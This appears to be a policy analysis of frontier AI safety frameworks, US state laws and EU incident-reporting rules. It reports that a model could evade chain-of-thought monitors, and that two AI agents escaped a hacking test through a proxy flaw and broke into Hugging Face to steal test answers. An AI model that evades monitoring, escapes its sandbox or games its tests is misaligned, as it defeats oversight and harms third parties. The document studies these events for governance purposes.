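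Monitoring is one of the main safeguards that the Critical label triggered. It depends partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The safeguard has therefore become weaker in the model that needs it.

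The two designations also show how much depends on the company's handling of uncertainty. In February, OpenAI applied the High label on a finding of "cannot rule out". In August, it tightened controls immediately after the same finding but took another 25 days to apply the Critical label. It then judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model within two days of applying the label. This was consistent with the framework, which treats Critical as a reason to halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so the label does not mean that a model is too dangerous to release.

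### How frameworks spread

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first one that September and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its own in December, and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2024, 16 companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later.

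Companies promised safety policies faster than they published them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. At least eight of the 20 signatories had therefore not published one more than a year and a half after the summit. The twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Most are American. Naver is South Korean, G42 is based in Abu Dhabi and Cohere is Canadian, but no Chinese company is on the list.

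METR also compared what the twelve policies contain.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Protections when a model is deployed | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A plan to update the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
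| Tests that draw out the model's full ability | 7 |

Three of the twelve policies have no capability thresholds, the feature that gives a framework its if-then structure. By a count of METR's entries, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements. Amazon's has eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and NVIDIA's five each, and Cohere's four.

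The companies also focus on different risks. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment. Cohere concentrates on familiar harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, which brings its policy closer to what AI ethics researchers usually mean by safety.

METR's table shows whether an element is present, not how strong it is. A sentence saying that a board might provide oversight would count as accountability, just as a binding contract with an outside auditor would. METR also has an interest in the subject because it first proposed such frameworks, although the table relies on published text that anyone can check.

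### From promise to legal duty

The first legal requirement came from the EU, whose AI Act has required labs to assess and mitigate the most serious risks of their models since August 2025. The Act imposes these duties, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out a safety framework as a way to meet them, although Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes a policy like OpenAI's as mandatory under the Act. The EU could not enforce the duties until August 2026, so for the first year a lab risked little by doing the minimum.

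The Code is more exact than most earlier frameworks. According to METR, a signatory must divide each serious risk into measurable levels based on what a model can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has already reached.

That last requirement affects OpenAI because Critical is the highest level in its 2025 framework. Once Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks, the framework had no higher level for them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was already rewriting the framework. If the new version is also meant to satisfy the Code, it will need to describe a level above the current Critical.

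California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require a framework. A lab must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but the thresholds don't have to be measurable. The first lab adopted a framework in the same year that METR proposed the idea, and a little over two years later American law explicitly required one.

### Where the wording is loose

Many thresholds depend on whether a model's help counts as significant or meaningful, and two compliance officers could disagree about that after seeing the same test results. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, in the version that METR compared, covers a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft's High level requires "meaningful uplift" for someone with a similar education. OpenAI asks whether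 a novice gets meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, while G42 considers a person with only introductory biology.

Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because, in its view, they leave useful flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which leave less to argue about. But a score can go out of date within months, so a fixed pass mark may stop measuring the danger it was meant to measure. OpenAI learned so little from Astra's 100% on ExploitBench that it had to build a new test.

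The earliest frameworks were looser still. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which graded models by "AI Safety Levels" but had not yet set out the details of level 4 and above. Kasirzadeh feared that safety standards would therefore keep changing, with strict measures always postponed to a later level. She also objected that nobody had justified the numbers in the definition of a catastrophe, and that a lab could place its own model one level too low without consequences. Anthropic has since replaced that version, but the last criticism still applies widely. OpenAI's leaders, for example, make the final decision about OpenAI's models.

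A lab can also loosen its own rules. OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it was willing to consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, such an adjustment could not raise the overall level of risk, though OpenAI would presumably assess that itself.

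Loose wording led to two disputes in 2026. In the first, critics claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex's High label obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting deceptively or working against its developers. OpenAI replied that the duty applied only to a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which this one had not demonstrated.

The framework's wording partly supports both sides. Its table lists risks in one column and required safeguards in the next. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the risk column. The critics' reading fits this layout better, though it isn't the only possible one. The model's autonomy was also a matter of degree. OpenAI's system card reported signs of improved long-horizon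 autonomy, but improvement doesn't prove that the model could carry out a serious attack from start to finish on its own.

The second dispute followed the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, agreed but thought OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the definition refers to zero-day exploits of all severity levels and the flaws used in the breach might not have been severe enough.

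That loophole affects only the first part of the definition. A model can also reach Critical by inventing and executing a new attack on a hardened target. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack was new or whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. On 1 September it said that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical and that Astra had played no part in the breach. The models that carried out the breach had therefore not been designated Critical.

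No one outside OpenAI could settle either argument from the text at the time. Such ambiguity is a practical problem, and it becomes more serious where the law binds a lab to its published framework, as in California.

### Whether looseness helped adoption

In 2023 and early 2024, frameworks were probably high in ambiguity and low in conflict, which would make them an experimental measure in Matland's scheme. This classification is a judgement, and it has to rest on evidence from before the Seoul commitments. The best evidence of ambiguity is that Anthropic's first policy left its upper levels undefined. As evidence of low conflict, Anthropic told customers in 2023 that its policy would not alter current uses of Claude or make its products harder to get. The policy required very little of the lab at the time and would become burdensome only if a certain kind of model arrived.

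Matland's scheme predicts that a measure of this kind will be adopted quickly but practiced very unevenly. Adoption has been fast, as predicted. The documents also vary, covering between four and nine of METR's elements, but this is only indirect evidence about practice.

Anthropic's later behaviour gives some support to the idea that looseness mattered. In 2024, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, which Newsom later vetoed. Amodei argued that the science of testing models was too young for detailed rules. Anthropic, which had written the first framework, accepted the idea but objected to a law that would fix too much of the content too soon.

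Yet METR's counts don't match the ambiguity of each element very closely, and self-interest explains them at least as well as vagueness does. The three elements that all twelve policies share are easy to word vaguely, as the theory would suggest. But eleven of the twelve include security for model weights, which is fairly concrete and can be expensive. A simpler explanation is that the weights are a lab's most valuable property, which it would want to protect from thieves anyway. Only eight policies include conditions for halting development, and a halt is the element most likely to make a lab lose its lead.

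The two explanations, vagueness and cost, are hard to separate because vague promises usually also cost little to keep. A fair test would need a framework that was clear and cheap, or one that was vague and expensive, offered to the same labs at about the same time. The weight-security figure comes closest to such a test, and it supports the cost explanation.

### What labs do with their frameworks

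Readers can't tell from a published framework whether the lab follows it. The Midas Project gave mostly low grades for the Seoul commitments, which suggests that most of the leading labs fall well short. But the group also publicly criticizes OpenAI, so its grades are best read as an informed critic's judgment that the gaps are large, with Anthropic somewhat ahead.

OpenAI's handling of its cyber thresholds is in one respect better evidence of how frameworks work in practice, because it shows one affecting a product. The company restricted functions that customers wanted, delayed parts of Astra's development and accepted higher computing costs. Outsiders can observe the restrictions, but they must rely on OpenAI's account of most of the test results.

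It is difficult to know how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites both the Hugging Face breach and the evidence that Astra might be Critical as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. The breach alone would have put any company under pressure to act. The framework may still have made a difference by giving people inside the company a ready-made label and a list of actions as a starting point for their argument.

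Frameworks also seem to have anticipated more than some observers allow. In April 2025, at least one lab, OpenAI, had already defined its Critical threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems. A year later, Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS says Mythos crossed a threshold that existing voluntary frameworks "were not designed to anticipate". However, in August 2026 OpenAI did not have a full set of controls ready to use when its own model reached that threshold.

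### Whether frameworks forestall regulation

Critics such as Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that labs use safety practices to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. On their account, labs say that model testing is rigorous enough for the public to rely on if-then commitments, but also that it is "nascent", so governments should fund more research and hold off on detailed law. The research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific, and governments keep putting off binding rules.

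Yew and Judge have good evidence that labs call their evaluations scientific and also call the science immature. OpenAI's framework promised "science-backed" evaluations, but in 2023 the company told the US government that the science of AI risk assessment was nascent. Amodei used the same word in his letter about SB 1047. Yew and Judge don't claim that testing is useless or that the people who do it are insincere, and a practice can protect the public while also protecting a company from regulation.

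The difficulty for this argument is that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted framework requirements, and the EU has its Code. CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. On this view, frameworks helped legislators by providing a text that companies had already shown they could accept, and by making it awkward for a lab to argue at a hearing that it could not write a document it had already published.

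Both accounts may be partly right. Frameworks did not prevent regulation, but they probably influenced what it contains. SB 53 borrows the labs' vocabulary of thresholds and tiers, and it lets each lab set its own thresholds. Nobody can know what California would have passed if no lab had published a framework. The veto of SB 1047 suggests that a much stricter bill would have struggled to become law anyway, but a legislature with no industry text to copy might have written its own thresholds.

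Labs and legislators can also define catastrophe very differently. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack on a hospital network that killed 200 patients would meet California's threshold but fall below OpenAI's.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Using one public document to satisfy two governments could be sensible, but it could also leave the company's most demanding promises in the Preparedness Framework, which is harder for a court to enforce.

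## One frontier AI law copied from California to New York and Illinois

Three American states legally require safety frameworks, using largely the same text. California enacted it in September 2025. New York replaced its own stricter bill with it six months later, and Illinois passed a third version in the summer of 2026.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
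| June 2025 | An expert group publishes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy; New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amends it |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the amendment |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
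| 1 January 2027 | The New York and Illinois acts take effect |

SB 53 doesn't state when it takes effect. It mentions 1 January 2027 only as the due date for state agencies' first reports, which may be why CSIS dated the start of the law a year late.

### The veto and the California Report

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required a lab to write a safety protocol before training a large model and to be able to shut the model down, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

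Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. But he accepted the bill's aim and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

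When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li would propose new rules. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had publicly opposed the bill and ran an AI company that had raised $230 million. Even so, the group's final report, published in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and a month later Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to include its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

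The report called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning. Labs hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. The accumulated evidence is meant to inform later laws. The paper is sympathetic to the policy, and its writers are close to it. One has since joined the California office that receives the labs' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

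Legislators changed SB 53 again before they passed it. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version that required audits from 2030 and set the casualty threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100. The final act dropped the audit requirement but lowered the threshold to more than 50, which made that part of the bill stricter. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

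SB 53 does little to address the objections in Newsom's veto message. It still identifies models by the computation used to train them, regardless of where a lab deploys them. Its yearly review of definitions partly meets his demand for adaptability. He probably signed it because it required much less of the labs than the bill he vetoed.

### Disclosure in place of prescribed outcomes

SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report with each model it releases, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework covering ten topics, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments with each release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a summary of any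 assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

A lab may change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The act therefore requires a lab to keep its current promises but doesn't set a minimum for what it must promise.

The New York legislature's original bill, by contrast, barred a lab from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. Suppose tests suggested that a new model could guide a trained biologist through making a pathogen, and the lab released it anyway because its framework allowed that. Under the original New York bill, the attorney general could have argued that the release created an unreasonable risk, even if the lab had followed its framework. Under California's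 SB 53, the attorney general would have to show that the lab broke its framework, misled the public or failed to file a required document.

The deployment ban scores high on ambiguity because two compliance officers could easily disagree about when a risk becomes unreasonable. They would mostly agree on what SB 53 requires them to publish, so that duty is low in ambiguity. But the act is clear because it leaves the hardest question, how safe a model has to be, to each lab, so the safety standard is only as specific as the lab's own framework.

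The maximum penalties also fell. According to the law firm Pillsbury, SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whatever the training cost. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

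SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but its civil penalty applies only to "a large frontier developer". New York and Illinois copied this gap along with the rest of the text.

### How New York exchanged its bill for California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*, more than three months before California had a law to copy. Governor Kathy Hochul then used a New York practice called a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill after legislators agree to pass changes to it as a second bill. No rule forces legislators to pass the changes, but no legislature has yet failed to do so, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way.

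Hochul gave at least a general reason for moving towards California's text. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, write that she gave no public explanation, and suggest that California's text seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Both motives may have mattered, since a company has good reason to fight a vague duty that carries a $10 million fine.

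The amendment repealed the original article and put a new one in its place.

| | New York, as passed in June 2025 | California SB 53 | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Financial test | Over $100 million in training costs | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
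| Casualties that count as catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50, in a single incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The new financial test changes which companies the law covers. A start-up with no sales that has raised $2 billion and spends $150 million training one very capable model would have been a large developer under the original bill. Under the amended act, it would need no framework until its revenue passed $500 million.

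New York also gave up a clause on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, when it adopted the law Newsom had signed in California. The original New York bill counted some of these smaller models as frontier models even if their own training used fewer than 10^26 operations. The clause partly addressed Newsom's worry about small but dangerous models.

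The amended act still differs from California's. California requires a lab to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York also kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and created an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. That office can write further reporting and publication rules, so the two states' requirements could diverge again without another vote in either legislature.

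Judging by the dates alone, New York's stricter original act seems to have been in force for eight days, although both chambers had already voted to replace it. The act was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, which the law firm Alston & Bird calculated as 19 March 2026. She signed the amendment that replaced it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

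### Illinois copied from both states

Illinois legislators replaced the whole text of a bill from January 2025. The Senate passed the new version on 21 May 2026 and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The definition of catastrophic risk shows how closely New York and Illinois copied California. In all three states, the deaths, injuries or damage must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's or user's control. (Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois law adds fraud, but the statute lists only theft "by false pretense".) All three laws share the same exclusions, such as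 publicly available information and lawful activity by the federal government. A medical software error that killed 60 patients would probably fall outside all three laws, because it involves none of the listed causes.

The wording also shows which parts Illinois took from each state. Its list of framework topics uses California's "approaches" rather than New York's "handles". Its penalties and its requirement that large developers file a statement of their ownership follow New York. Both states penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing, but neither defines the term, a mistake two drafters would be unlikely to make independently.

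Copying can also bring back a provision that another state dropped. The main duty Illinois added is an annual audit, and its central sentence closely follows one in an earlier New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act. New York's amended act does not require an annual audit. A separate Illinois bill from February 2026 proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's planned CalCompute, according to the Illinois General Assembly's synopsis, but SB 315 left the cluster out.

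The speed of the copying fits the prediction for a measure with clear paperwork and little conflict, though classifying it this way is again a judgement. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in February 2026 that many companies seemed unlikely to lobby hard against rules like SB 53. That low conflict may help explain Illinois, but Hochul had already made her decision the previous December. The evidence for New York is older and less direct. The labs had opposed SB 1047, which showed that a stricter bill would meet resistance.

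### Whistleblower clauses

California's law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the lab has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger. The protection also covers warnings about a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models. Engineers outside the safety team must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

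A large developer must also run an internal channel through which employees can send warnings anonymously. It must update the employee who sent a warning every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter, except any the employee has accused. If an employee sues and shows that a warning contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

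Illinois copied California's whistleblower protection and internal reporting channel. AGORA's copy of SB 53 contains the same channel requirement, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the channel as an Illinois improvement on California. Illinois left out California's rule on the burden of proof and instead added the act to its general whistleblower statute, which protects employees in any job who report a violation in good faith.

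New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, although an earlier version did. Phillips-Robins and Singer think this is probably because New York's existing employment law may already apply. The omission could matter because SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials no express right to inspect a lab, so much of the checking depends on people inside the company.

### A threshold that outlasted its source

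The 10^26 operations figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to decide which companies had to report their training runs to the federal government. SB 1047 drew on concepts from that order, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted before the veto. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the number had reached the states. All three laws repeat the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

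The spread of the number is weak evidence that it is the right one, because the states copied it from each other. A shared number is also useful even if it is not the right one, since a lab needs to do the calculation only once.

The agreement between the three acts may not last. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to its act's definitions by 1 January 2027. New York's new office must recommend changes to its act from 2028, and Illinois's emergency agency from 2029. California's department has to consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, but none of the acts directs officials to stay consistent with the other states. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27, a lab could need a framework for a model in Illinois but not in California.

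### Identical laws or stricter ones

OpenAI wants the next states to pass identical laws, which would together act as a national standard while Congress has not set one. Anthropic would prefer each new state law to be stricter than the last.

Identical laws let a lab write one framework and spend its money on safety work rather than on reconciling fifty different laws. But the first state to act sets the standard for everyone, and California acted before anybody had seen how such a law worked. Later states can correct early mistakes by changing the law, but this gives companies a reason to fight every new bill, because a concession in one state becomes the starting point in the next.

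The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws already amount to a de facto national standard, since labs offer the same models everywhere. If that is right, Illinois's stricter law, which requires an audit, may be enough on its own to change practice nationally, because the auditor will examine much the same framework that the lab publishes for California.

Pending bills vary in how closely they follow SB 53. Massachusetts S.2630 stays close to it, whereas Michigan HB 4668 would require an outside audit. Phillips-Robins and Singer also mention a Utah bill that overlaps with SB 53. Utah has a Republican governor, while the three states that have passed the law so far all had Democratic ones, so it would be a useful test of whether the law can spread across party lines.

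### The federal case for preemption

Preemption means federal law overrides state law. Its supporters argue that dozens of conflicting state laws would burden AI companies and slow American development. In 2025, Congress rejected two attempts to bar state AI regulation. In the first, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium from a budget bill.

President Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard that would override state laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority, since it has never regulated AI developers in this way. They also note that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published version did not. The order did not deter Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act eight days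 later.

Three states have nearly the same frontier safety rules, which weakens the argument that state laws conflict, at least in this area. It does not settle whether Congress should act, because a rule that states keep copying could just as well be a federal one. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. The harder disagreement is over what a federal law should require. The states would lose little under one as strict as SB 53, but a weaker one would remove protections they already have.

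The three acts differ in how much of each a federal standard could replace. In New York and California, an approved federal rule can replace only the duty to report incidents, and a lab must still publish a framework for the state. Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that a lab could meet all of New York's requirements by following an approved federal rule, but the statute is narrower. Illinois would accept an approved federal standard in place of its entire act, but only if that standard required independent audits at least as strict as its own.

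## Incident reporting

Governments largely agree that labs should report serious incidents. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all require labs to tell an authority when a model causes serious harm, and in October 2026 the White House demanded much the same. But governments disagree about which events count. OpenAI notified the EU after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while California officials said the breach fell below their state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

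### The parts of a reporting rule

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and describes a reporting system by seven features, including its policy goal, how far a risk must have materialised before anyone has to report it, and whether reporters can stay anonymous. A lab's compliance officer mostly needs to know which incidents must be reported, who reports them, to whom, how quickly, and what happens afterwards.

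The hardest part of a reporting law to settle is which events count as incidents. The paper includes near misses as well as events that caused real harm. Reports of near misses give officials more warnings, but officials must also read about many events that caused no harm. Reporting only disasters is very little work for labs, but officials learn almost nothing until the first disaster happens.

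The developer usually has the records of an incident, but the victim may notice it first. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI did not reveal until 21 July that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Illinois will let anyone file a report, so a victim could write to the state without knowing whose model was responsible. But the state has to review only the reports that developers send.

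Who receives an incident report affects what a lab is willing to write in it. A regulator can act on the report at once, including against the lab that sent it, but an agency with no power to punish may receive franker accounts.

Under most rules, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so a lab that takes three months to notice one can still report on time.

An incident report can lead to a penalty or an investigation. It can also help developers fix the fault, evaluators see which safeguards failed, and insurers estimate the risk. Most of these other uses require someone to share the lesson outside the lab.

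### The rules compared

The table compares the main rules, although New York's and Illinois's are not yet in force.

| Rule | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline | Near misses | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "Serious incidents" that lead to one of four kinds of harm | EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Only as background to a serious incident | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
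| California SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No general duty | Up to $1 million, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Closely follows California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No general duty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | No general duty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
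| White House demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving a lab's models | Affected parties and the public; a federal process is in preparation | Immediately | Unclear | None named |
| Federal practices, October 2026 | "Control incidents" | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Yes, with their own definition | None |

The table leaves out the states' 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Congress could add a further rule through the draft Great American AI Act.

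The Illinois General Assembly kept the 72-hour deadline in the version of SB 315 that both chambers passed, but labs can meet it with a first report that gives only the date, the reasons why the event qualifies and a short description. They may amend the report later. Labs must start reporting when the act takes effect in January 2027, a year before they must publish a framework.

The EU Code asks for a longer report. It also lets a lab leave gaps in its first report if the lab records what is missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code's shortest deadline, two days, covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code covers near misses only indirectly, by requiring a lab to describe any pattern it finds in its monitoring that could be connected to the serious incident, which may include data on near misses.

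Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes the EU fine for failing to report. The law firm adds that users harmed by an incident may sue. For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have also agreed to share some information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the agreement's use unclear, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings the labs have exchanged.

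### The Hugging Face breach under state law

The breach began on 9 July, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes how an agent reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in a package-cache proxy, a server that stores copies of software for other machines. The agents then entered Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions.

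Illinois's definition follows California's, so its text shows how a state official would approach the case. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
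- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the clauses on lost control and stolen weights don't apply because there is no report that anyone was hurt. The catastrophe clause doesn't apply either, since the reported harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Illinois also excludes losses in equity value, so any fall in Hugging Face's market value from the breach would not have counted towards the $1 billion.

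That leaves the deception clause, the only one that doesn't require death, injury or damage. An official who wanted a report could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by leaving the test environment, and that OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to measure hacking, not escape. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a flaw in a server isn't deception, and that a hacking test is supposed to provoke hacking. Even if the official won both points, the escape would still have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether it does probably depends on how much an official infers from one escape about the model's future behavior.

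California officials concluded that the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. That reading is defensible, and for most of the definition it is the only reasonable one. New York and Illinois would probably have reached the same conclusion under their acts, even though their deadlines are 12 days shorter than California's.

Arnold and Llerena argued within weeks of the breach that it showed a need for better rules on sharing information. Their argument is convincing because two of the world's most capable models had broken into another company, and the first American law on frontier AI safety let the developer decide whether to tell the state.

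### The Hugging Face breach under EU law

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised the confusion.

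The breach doesn't clearly fit any of the four. Serious harm to property is perhaps the nearest, but people could disagree about whether an intrusion into a company's computers harms its property, and about how much intrusion is serious. If the agents had exposed personal data, a lawyer might cite fundamental rights instead. The Act's wording is both broader and less certain than California's because it includes indirect harm and sets no number of victims.

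Official guidance has not helped labs much. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft of its guidelines on serious incidents, notes that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". It borrows a general idea from other EU rules, which treat an incident as an unplanned deviation in how something performs. But the law firm Freshfields points out that the draft concerns only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. The draft does not cover the separate article that sets out the duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

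The Act also may not apply to the breach. It generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI was running an internal test, and according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers say the exemption covers this kind of test.

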